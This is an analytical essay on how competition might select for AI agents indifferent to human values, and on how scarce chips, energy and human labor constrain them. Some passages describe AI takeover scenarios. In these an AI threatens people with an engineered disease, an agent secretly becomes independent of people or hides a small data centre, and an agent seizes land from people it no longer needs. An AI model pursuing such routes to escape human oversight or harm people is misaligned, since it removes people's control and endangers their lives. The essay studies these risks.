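In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Some of them value humour, love or art for its own sake, while others do only what helps them multiply. Humans probably enjoy many such things because these things once helped people survive or find a mate. Dancing well, for example, shows health and coordination that are hard to fake. But minds that can inspect one another's code would not need such displays. Bostrom worries that the fittest minds may be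 those that do dull, repetitive work all the time and enjoy none of it.

In Bostrom's other scenario, people who have uploaded themselves to computers hand over their mental tasks, one by one, to specialised programs that do them better. Each step makes them more productive, but the economy may end up consisting of programs that experience nothing. Bostrom offers both scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts. In both, competition keeps producing complex and intelligent systems but eliminates what people value about being intelligent.

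### A race for empty stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) built a mathematical model of a race to colonise space. Colonists launch "seeds", craft that start a colony at another star and later launch more seeds. He assumes that colonists differ in what they want, that nobody can enforce property rights over an empty star, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to determine which colonists lead.

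Let x be the distance a seed travels and T the time between founding one colony and founding the next. Leaving aside the fixed cost of a launch site, a colony with resources R can launch R/C seeds if each one costs C. If only one seed in A survives the journey, each colony founds

G = R/(CA)

new colonies on average. Waiting longer before launching increases R, but it also increases T. The colonists at the front will be those with the highest speed x/T that still keeps G at 1 or more.

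If each colony at the front founded two others, some colonies could launch seeds earlier, with fewer resources, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead, and this would continue until the leading colonies founded only one successor each, however many seeds they launched.

A leading colony therefore has no resources to spare. If its lineage puts 1% of each colony's resources into something else, G falls to 0.99. At that speed, the lineage will have about 90% as many colonies at the front after ten generations as it started with, but only about 0.004% as many after 1,000. *Space races* makes a related point about Hanson's model, in which short journeys produce many generations for selection to act over. If seeds can travel much farther in one trip, there are fewer generations and less selection.

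Competitive pressure is also strongest at the colonization front. Hanson predicts large, quiet regions behind it with vast unused resources, because few colonists stay there and those who do are hurrying to catch up.

### Two states run by AI

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, applies the same argument to Earth. It describes two hypothetical states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to satisfying its people's every desire. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it becomes more powerful. The second state might conquer the first and eventually decide to do without its own people.

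*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how people could lose out even if no government meant to neglect them. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. These needs give institutions a reason to treat people well, whatever their leaders care about. As AI systems take over the work, that reason weakens, and an institution that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. The losses can also reinforce one another. People who earn less have less political influence, for example, so they find it harder to stop laws that reduce their income further.

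Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens' work, and many of them are unresponsive to their citizens. Norway's government is responsive, probably because the country had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Governments can therefore serve their citizens for reasons other than depending on them, but this evidence is only partial because Norway still needs its people for nearly everything except the oil.

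Scientific American recommends that people try to stay economically useful. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith argues that this won't work in the long run without severe limits on competition, because advanced AI will eventually do almost every job better. But he separates the work from the values that direct it. Parents who can't fight well can still keep their children safe by hiring a security guard. AI systems could do all the work while people decided what the work was for. People's goals could then survive if people stayed in charge and pursuing those goals didn't slow growth too much.

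### How a small cost adds up

Suppose two agents start out equal in size. One invests everything and grows at a continuous rate g per year. The other diverts a share d of its growth to something it values, so it grows at g(1 − d). After t years, the second agent's size as a fraction of the first's is

e^(−dgt).

If both agents can grow at 5% a year and the second diverts 1% of its returns to other goals, it will be 61% of its rival's size after 1,000 years and under 1% after 10,000. The table shows results for other shares.

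| Share of growth diverted | Relative size after 1,000 years | Relative size after 10,000 years | Rival's doublings before the agent is half its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 61% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 61% | 0.7% | 100 |
| 10% | 0.7% | Almost zero | 10 |

The last column applies at any growth rate, because how far the agent falls behind depends only on how much its rival has grown. The 10,000-year figures are misleading, because growing at 5% for that long would multiply the rival's size by about 10^217, and growth would reach physical limits long before then. Yudkowsky's self-copying machines would need 266 doublings to outnumber the atoms in the visible universe. After its rival had doubled that many times, an agent that diverted 1% of its growth would still be about 16% as large as the rival.

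Once growth ends, the pressure on agents to give up their other goals depends on whether property is secure. If it is, an agent can spend its whole income on art without reducing its wealth. If rivals can seize what it owns or replace its copies with theirs, the losses from even a small disadvantage can keep adding up.

It also matters how the agent's spending is set. Spending 1% of its wealth every year is far worse than diverting 1% of its growth, because it reduces growth from 5% to 4%. After 1,000 years, the agent would have less than 0.01% of its rival's wealth. A fixed cost is much less harmful. If an agent with initial wealth W spends a constant amount c each year, its relative size never falls below

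1 − c/(gW).

If the cost c is 1% of the agent's initial wealth, the agent's wealth settles at 80% of its rival's, because the cost shrinks as a share of the growing economy.

The more generous state therefore loses almost everything only if its spending on people grows along with its economy. Spending might grow that way if the state tried to satisfy every desire, but probably wouldn't if it fed, housed and cared for a stable population. The state would still be in danger if its neighbour could conquer a country 20% smaller than itself.

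### Growing first and spending later

Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*, replied to this kind of pessimism in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people living happy, interesting lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could do almost exactly as well as the Locusts. They could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start creating happy lives. Until then, their probes would only need to carry the instructions for doing so. He guessed that this might slow them by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is less than the difference chance events would make.

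Even that delay would eventually matter in an endless universe, but the expansion of our universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has to end. Extra speed also becomes less useful as the unclaimed galaxies run out, so the Eudaimonians could stop wasting resources on it before the end. They would keep their goal, although they couldn't recover the resources they had already wasted.

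Similarly, if the growing agent that likes art invests everything for 1,000 years, it keeps up with its rival and then has an enormous fortune to spend. As with instrumental convergence, competition favours the patience to do this, but not any particular use of the fortune.

An impatient agent does much worse. In a standard economic model of saving, an agent that discounts the future by 1% a year consumes 1% of its wealth every year, the rate that left an agent with less than 0.01% of its rival's wealth.

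Waiting fails if competition never eases, because there is always a reason to wait another year. A patient agent that never spends anything is in practice no different from a Locust. Waiting also fails if the agent can't defend what it owns once it stops investing, or if its goal changes during the wait. Hanson accepts that patient colonists could succeed, but thinks they would need a lot of foresight and self-control. This may be easier for AI systems than for people, since a designer might be able to build in the self-control, and error correction could help preserve the goal.

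Benjamin Franklin tried something similar in his will. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen, and asked that part of the money keep growing for 200 years. By 1990 the funds had grown to about $6.5 million, but apprenticeships of the kind Franklin had in mind had mostly disappeared, and people argued about how to spend the money.

### Copying what works

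Shulman's Eudaimonians succeed by doing what the Locusts do for as long as it helps. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a general version of this idea. He assumes that a group of people can match any strategy an AI with unwanted goals uses to influence the long-term future, and gain about as much influence if they have similar resources. They wouldn't need to know yet what they wanted, because they could gather influence useful for almost any goal.

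Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could form 99 groups that each have as many resources as the AI and copy its strategy. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI on average, so people would keep about 99% of the influence.

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a reasonable starting point and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to make AI systems pursue human goals. In that case, "build a very intelligent AI" would be a good strategy for whoever shared the AI's goals and a bad one for everyone else. Some strategies also work only for a majority. For example, an agent may gain by dealing mainly with others who share its values, but this helps little if few others do.

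People could also lose influence over the long-term future by spending on the present. If they put only a tenth of their resources into that influence and the AI puts in everything, the AI's share could rise from 1% to about 10%. Christiano sees this as a one-time loss. He is right under the growth formula if people set the tenth aside and let it grow, but the loss will compound if they keep spending from it each year.

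Wei Dai replied in the comments on Christiano's essay that even a one-time loss could remove much of the future's potential value. He also pointed out that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An AI that served people well could use such a strategy for them, but they would have to let it do things they couldn't check.

Copying successful strategies and waiting for competition to end can each fail even when the other works. If competition never ended, people might keep 99% of the world's resources by copying every successful strategy, but never be able to use them for anything except competing. If an AI used a strategy they couldn't copy, people might have too little influence to achieve their goals, even if competition ended in a century and left them plenty of time.

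### Goals that can't wait

Some goals require using resources now. People who want their families to live can't put off feeding them for 1,000 years. This may take only modest resources if the population is stable, but the need to keep people alive also makes human values vulnerable. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered disease, and people couldn't make the same threat in return, though the AI might be vulnerable to threats against its power supplies and factories. Christiano mentions freezing people and reviving them later as a last resort, but he doesn't expect it to be necessary.

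Goals can also rule out effective tactics. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that refuses to lie or steal while its rival is willing to do both. Waiting doesn't help, because an agent that objects to lying can't make up for a century of lies by being honest afterwards. An agent that objects to suffering has the same problem if the fastest way to expand is to create minds that suffer.

How much scruples disadvantage an agent depends on whether others punish agents that lack them. The client in the bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues had no way to detect lies, but where customers, courts or other AI systems can detect them, honesty might be only a small disadvantage or even help an agent compete.

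### Threats and war

In another of Christiano's examples, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% can't copy this threat, since they would lose far more than their opponents if they had to carry it out.

Caring about one's rival can be a disadvantage too. Suppose that an agent can start a war that it wins with probability q and that otherwise destroys both sides. Let its own victory be worth 1 to it and its rival's peaceful victory be worth v. If those are its only choices, it does better to give way whenever

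v > q.

An agent that sees nothing good in its rival's plans will never give way. One that thinks a world run by its rival would be 70% as good as its own will give way unless its chance of winning is above 70%. Over many such conflicts, more resources would go to agents with no sympathy for anyone else's goals. This would happen even if those agents were no stronger or more patient than others, but only if the conflicts were winner-takes-all. If the two sides can agree to divide what they are fighting over, both can do better than in a war.

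Christiano points out that a large majority could also defeat a minority. By the earlier formula for a balance of power, agents with 99% of the world's resources can stop an attack by the remaining 1% unless defence takes at least 99 times as many resources as attack. Some weapons might meet that condition. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A tiny minority could threaten everyone if anyone could trigger it.

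The same reader sees about an 80% chance that defence will have the advantage in space, and estimates that leaving locust-like agents unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about such things, and there is no evidence from actual interstellar wars.

### Which values would expansion favour?

In a series of forum posts, *What values will control the Future?*, Buhler (2023) argues that expansion selects for certain values. Some values make agents quicker to claim new territory, so, other things being equal, those values should be more common among the civilisations that claim the most.

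Buhler thinks that concern about suffering may be one of the values that lose out in competition. An agent that wants to create happiness but also to prevent suffering has a reason to delay settling other stars while it considers whether settlement would cause suffering and how to avoid it, whereas an agent that wants only to create as much happiness as possible, whatever suffering results, can start at once.

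Shulman's reply works less well against this argument, because thinking about whether to expand is most useful before expansion begins. How much territory a civilisation loses by pausing depends on where its competitors start. Suppose two civilisations in distant galaxies expand at nearly the speed of light, and one waits 1,000 years before starting. The boundary where they meet moves by only about 500 light-years, which is trivial if the galaxies are millions of light-years apart. But if both start from the same planet, the one that leaves first could reach nearly every star before the other.

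Selection for haste should therefore be much stronger within a civilisation than between distant ones. It is probably weak on Earth today, because nobody has started settling other stars. A cautious group could avoid losing the race by claiming territory first and deciding later how to use it, provided that claiming it didn't itself cause suffering.

Carlsmith thinks locust-like values are the hardest case. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which would make no sense to an agent that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips. Few designers would want to build a locust, but agents may come to value power for its own sake after pursuing it for other reasons, as some people do with money. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want also doesn't have to spend effort keeping their goals stable.

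A future dominated by locusts might still contain some of what people value. Locusts that build spaceships and fight wars would need to be very intelligent. If any intelligent agent that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Carlsmith leaves open whether they would be, and he is less hopeful that pleasure or kindness to the weak would survive.

### Agreements to compete less

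Agents that all want something besides growth have a reason to limit competition with each other. If every agent agreed to spend the same share of its growth on its own goals, none would fall behind the others. Carlsmith compares this with an arms race in which both sides would be better off with fewer weapons. He is fairly optimistic that such problems can be solved, because everyone involved wants a solution and future technology may make promises easier to enforce.

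According to Hanson (2008), the character of future colonists depends on how strongly people's descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Biologists can predict animal behaviour from selection and hard limits because animals coordinate only locally, within a body or a group. If future agents coordinated on a much larger scale, such predictions would be less reliable.

A locust has no reason to sign an agreement to grow more slowly, so agents with other goals would have to stop it by force or prevent anyone from creating it. How long they have depends on how much they divert to those goals. If they would otherwise grow at 5% a year but divert 1% of that growth, a locust that starts with 1% of all resources and grows at the full 5% will need about 9,200 years to reach half. If they instead spend 1% of their wealth each year, it will need only about 460. These figures assume that the locust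 wins by growing faster. If it could win a war while still small, the others might have very little time.

Preventing people from creating locusts could require close surveillance of anyone able to build advanced AI. Carlsmith warns that such control could become tyrannical, or could prevent learning and experiment as well as harmful competition. He still thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control, at least against locusts. The case for strict limits is strongest if attacking is easier than defending, since a small group of locusts could then do great harm. If defending is easier, agents with other goals could keep most of what they own without policing everyone else.

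## What do scarce resources and physical limits constrain?

An agent that outgrows its rivals still needs chips, electricity and land. Shortages of memory, chip packaging and grid connections are already slowing AI companies down. There are also physical limits, but most would constrain only an agent with far more energy than humanity uses today.

### Chips, memory and electricity in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest. It estimates that the site's computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego. Colossus 2 ranks second at about 946 megawatts. These estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the ranking is uncertain.

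The International Energy Agency (IEA) says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The world generated 32,402 terawatt-hours that year, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*, so data centres used about 1.5% of it. The IEA expects their use to roughly double by 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that the forecast would be higher if companies could get the parts they need.

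Memory is one of the scarcest parts. Three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM, the main type of working memory, and AI data centres will take roughly 70% of this year's supply, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. One of the three, SK Hynix, expects the shortage to last through 2030 and has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

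Electricity grids take longer to expand than chip factories. A new solar or wind farm takes one to five years to build, but power lines can take three to five times longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

These limits keep changing. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The chipmaker TSMC aims to raise its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, from about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027, according to industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Some experts expect a surplus of memory by 2029. Shares in the memory maker SK Hynix have lost about half their value since the middle of the year, partly because investors fear that AI spending will slow. If those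 investors are right, funding will constrain AI more than the supply of chips will.

Shortages also make competition more direct. When memory makers have sold their whole output, a company that gets more memory leaves less for its rivals, whereas Lewontin's bacteria had more broth than they needed. Expensive computing favours agents that use little of it, as in the market that charged for tokens.

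### Who keeps the machines running?

People mine the metals, run the chip factories, repair the power lines and replace broken parts. An agent that turned against them would risk losing their labor. How quickly the loss would affect the agent depends on what work they stopped doing.

Cutting off the electricity stops a data centre as soon as its backup power runs out, but refusing to replace broken chips takes years to have much effect. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, and about 220 of these faults were in the chips or their memory. If each of those 220 had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year and still had half after seven years. Many such faults need only a restart, so a real data centre would probably decline more slowly. Chip wear therefore gives people much less control than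 the sudden failures in Lo and Zhao's model.

The memory makers could also stop an agent from growing by refusing to sell to it, but they can't take back what they have already sold.

People also have to be willing to use their leverage. A power company that disconnects a data centre loses a large customer, and hospitals and banks may lose AI systems they rely on. The more useful AI becomes, the more such a shutdown hurts the people who order it.

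Robots that could mine, build and repair without human help would end most of the leverage people get from doing this work, but they would need to cover nearly the whole supply chain. A robot that can fix a power line still depends on people if only people can make its chips. Advanced chips require thousands of suppliers, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Replacing that chain would probably take much longer than building a capable robot.

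An agent might not need robots if enough people worked for it. Dictators depend on soldiers, farmers and engineers, yet some keep power for decades because anyone who disobeys alone risks punishment while everyone else carries on working. An agent with money could also pay people, many of whom might not know or care who their employer was.

Efficiency could weaken people's leverage too. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, although people have also started using AI for tasks that take hundreds or thousands of times more energy. If the tenfold improvement continued for three years, work that now needs 1,000 megawatts would need one megawatt. A few diesel generators could supply that, and a site that small would be much easier to hide.

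### How much energy is there?

Sunlight carries about 1,361 watts per square metre when it reaches Earth, and Earth blocks as much of it as a disc 6,371 kilometres in radius. The power it intercepts is therefore

1,361 × π × (6.371 × 10⁶)² ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts,

or about 174,000 terawatts. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts from all sources. Data centres' electricity use in 2025 averages out at 0.055 terawatts, and it grew by 17% that year. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to reach each level if that growth rate never changed, which is very unlikely.

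| Source or use of power | Terawatts | Multiple of human energy use | Years for data centres to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human energy use | 20 | 1 | 38 |
| Solar farms covering all land | about 1,500 | 75 | 65 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 | 8,700 | 95 |
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 232 |

The figure for solar farms assumes an average of 10 watts per square metre of land, allowing for night, clouds and the gaps between panels. At that rate, they could supply about 75 times human energy use, rather than the apparent 8,700 times, and supplying that much would leave no land for farms or forests.

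Heat could also become a problem long before energy ran out, because nearly all the energy a computer uses turns into heat. If agents on Earth used 1,740 terawatts from nuclear reactors, one hundredth of the sunlight Earth intercepts, they would add about 3.4 watts of heat per square metre of the planet's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a slightly larger effect, and climate scientists expect that to warm the planet by about 3°C. Chips can work at temperatures that would kill a wheat crop, so the heat would harm people much sooner than machines, and an agent that didn't care about people would have little reason to stop increasing its energy use at that point.

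### How efficient could computers become?

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's B200 chip draws about 1,000 watts and performs up to about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, so each operation takes about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is roughly 150 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. This comparison overstates the chip's inefficiency, because a single operation erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum.

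Ordinary transistors will probably run into other limits before they close most of that gap. But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which avoids erasing its intermediate results, could in principle use less energy. Nobody has built a large and useful one. *On eating the Sun* mentions a more distant limit from the physicist Seth Lloyd. He imagined a one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its own mass to perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, though there is no known practical way to build it.

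More efficient computing could reduce conflict over energy if agents had a fixed amount of work to do. A 150,000-fold improvement would let today's data centres do 150,000 times as much computing without more land. But an agent that wanted as much computing as possible would use the improvement and still take more land.

### What more computing can't speed up

Energy and chips would not let an agent predict everything. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow until the forecast is useless. If an error of size δ doubles every D days, it reaches size a after

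t = D log₂(a/δ) days.

If forecast errors double every two days, measurements ten times as accurate extend useful forecasts by less than a week. The real atmosphere is harder to forecast, because errors in small features such as clouds double within hours and then spread to larger features. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this limits detailed forecasts to a few weeks, however small the initial errors. More computing power helps run finer simulations and estimate the odds of different outcomes, but it can't supply missing measurements.

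But an agent can often steer events without predicting far ahead. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. Chaos can even help, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. In the 1980s, NASA used this sensitivity to send the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel.

Experiments impose a different kind of delay. If a fraction w of a project consists of waiting for physical results, and AI makes the rest k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

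1 / (w + (1 − w)/k).

If half the time in a project goes to waiting for experimental results, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed. An agent could reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments, simulating some of them or running thousands at once. But learning whether a drug is safe after five years of use may still take five years.

Some problems also leave little room to improve on the answers that ordinary computers find. A delivery driver who has to visit a hundred addresses could always go to the nearest unvisited one, but that route is typically about 25% longer than the shortest. Good methods on an ordinary computer get within about 2% of the shortest route, so an agent with a million times the computing power could save the driver only about 2% more.

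These limits are much less reassuring in a contest, where an agent only needs to do better than its rivals. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel. German forecasters expected the bad weather to continue, and Field Marshal Rommel went home for his wife's birthday. The Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June. Their forecasters had looked only a day or two ahead, and they owed much of their advantage to weather stations farther west, where the storms came from.

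The reply works less well when success depends on nature rather than on an opponent. Being better at physics than anyone else doesn't guarantee that a new type of chip factory will work. An agent planning to secretly become independent of people would face many such problems, and each failed attempt might give it away. Chaos and slow experiments therefore probably do more to delay a takeover than to decide who would win.

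### Does scarcity make an agent safer?

Scarcity, like rivals, can limit what an agent does without changing its goals. It can also make an agent more dangerous by giving it a reason to take resources that people are using. For example, an agent short of land and electricity may want to cover a wheat field in solar panels, while an agent with plenty of both would gain little from the field.

*But why would the AI kill us* argues that even living things are worth burning for energy. It roughly estimates that a square metre of the biosphere holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That seems about right for land. But all the living matter on Earth contains only about 2 × 10²² joules, or roughly a day and a half of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. An agent could burn that matter only once but could keep collecting sunlight, so the land under a forest would be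 worth far more to it in the long run than the trees.

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky rejects the common argument that a very powerful agent would leave Earth alone because space contains far more resources. Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, but he compares asking an AI to spare that sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse even though he could easily afford it.

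Yudkowsky's figure for sunlight is correct, but an agent that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would also have to keep the gap that lets light reach Earth moving with the planet. It could instead leave a fixed gap all the way around Earth's orbit, which would still give up only about 0.004% of the Sun's output.

The comparison with Arnault is weaker. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost him more than $600 billion, several times his wealth, so he has a good reason to refuse strangers, whereas an agent would have only one Earth to spare. Arnault and his company also pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, because they cared about the cathedral or their reputation. An agent that cared even slightly about people, or feared what other agents would do, might well give up a billionth of its energy. But Yudkowsky is right that having to give up so little isn't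 by itself a reason to spare Earth. And for an agent that hasn't yet left Earth, sparing the planet would mean giving up nearly everything within reach.

### Would trade be cheaper than conflict?

Economists have a reason to expect trade even between very unequal partners. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one repair. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up ten reports for every repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades four reports for one of the person's repairs, it ends up with six more reports than if it had made the repair itself, and the person ends up with three more than if they had written a report instead. The person has a comparative advantage in repairs because they give up fewer reports than the AI does to make one.

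This argument assumes that the person is there and has an hour to sell, but it doesn't show that the pay will cover the person's food. The AI will never pay more than ten reports for a repair, because it could make the repair itself by giving up ten reports. If it could use the land and energy that support the person for that hour to write 15 reports, it would do better without the person. The person would still have a comparative advantage, but couldn't earn enough from it to live.

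Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The animals were as strong as ever, but tractors had made their work worth less than their upkeep.

An AI could see a person's upkeep as a large use of land. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels on that area would produce about 20 kilowatts, enough to run roughly ten B200 chips with their servers and cooling. An agent with chips to spare would therefore compare a person's work with the work of ten chips. Today, the person would be more useful in many jobs, but more capable models and more efficient chips would shrink that advantage.

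People have one big advantage over horses, which is that they own the land. If an agent has to rent it, scarcity makes the owners richer, and they can live well without working. The earlier condition for an agent to stay peaceful was T > S − C. If it can buy what it wants at a price P instead of seizing it, its gain from trade is T = S − P, and the condition becomes

P < C.

A selfish agent buys land rather than seizing it as long as the price is lower than the cost of seizure. As that cost falls, so does the highest price that people can safely ask. If it were close to zero, people who sold their land to the agent would get little more than if the agent had taken it.

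For now, the chip shortage gives people some protection. A person's share of cropland could generate enough electricity to power ten more chips, but that electricity is of little use to an agent that can't get the chips. If AI-run factories made chips plentiful, agents would have a much stronger reason to want the land, and people would have much less to withhold from them.
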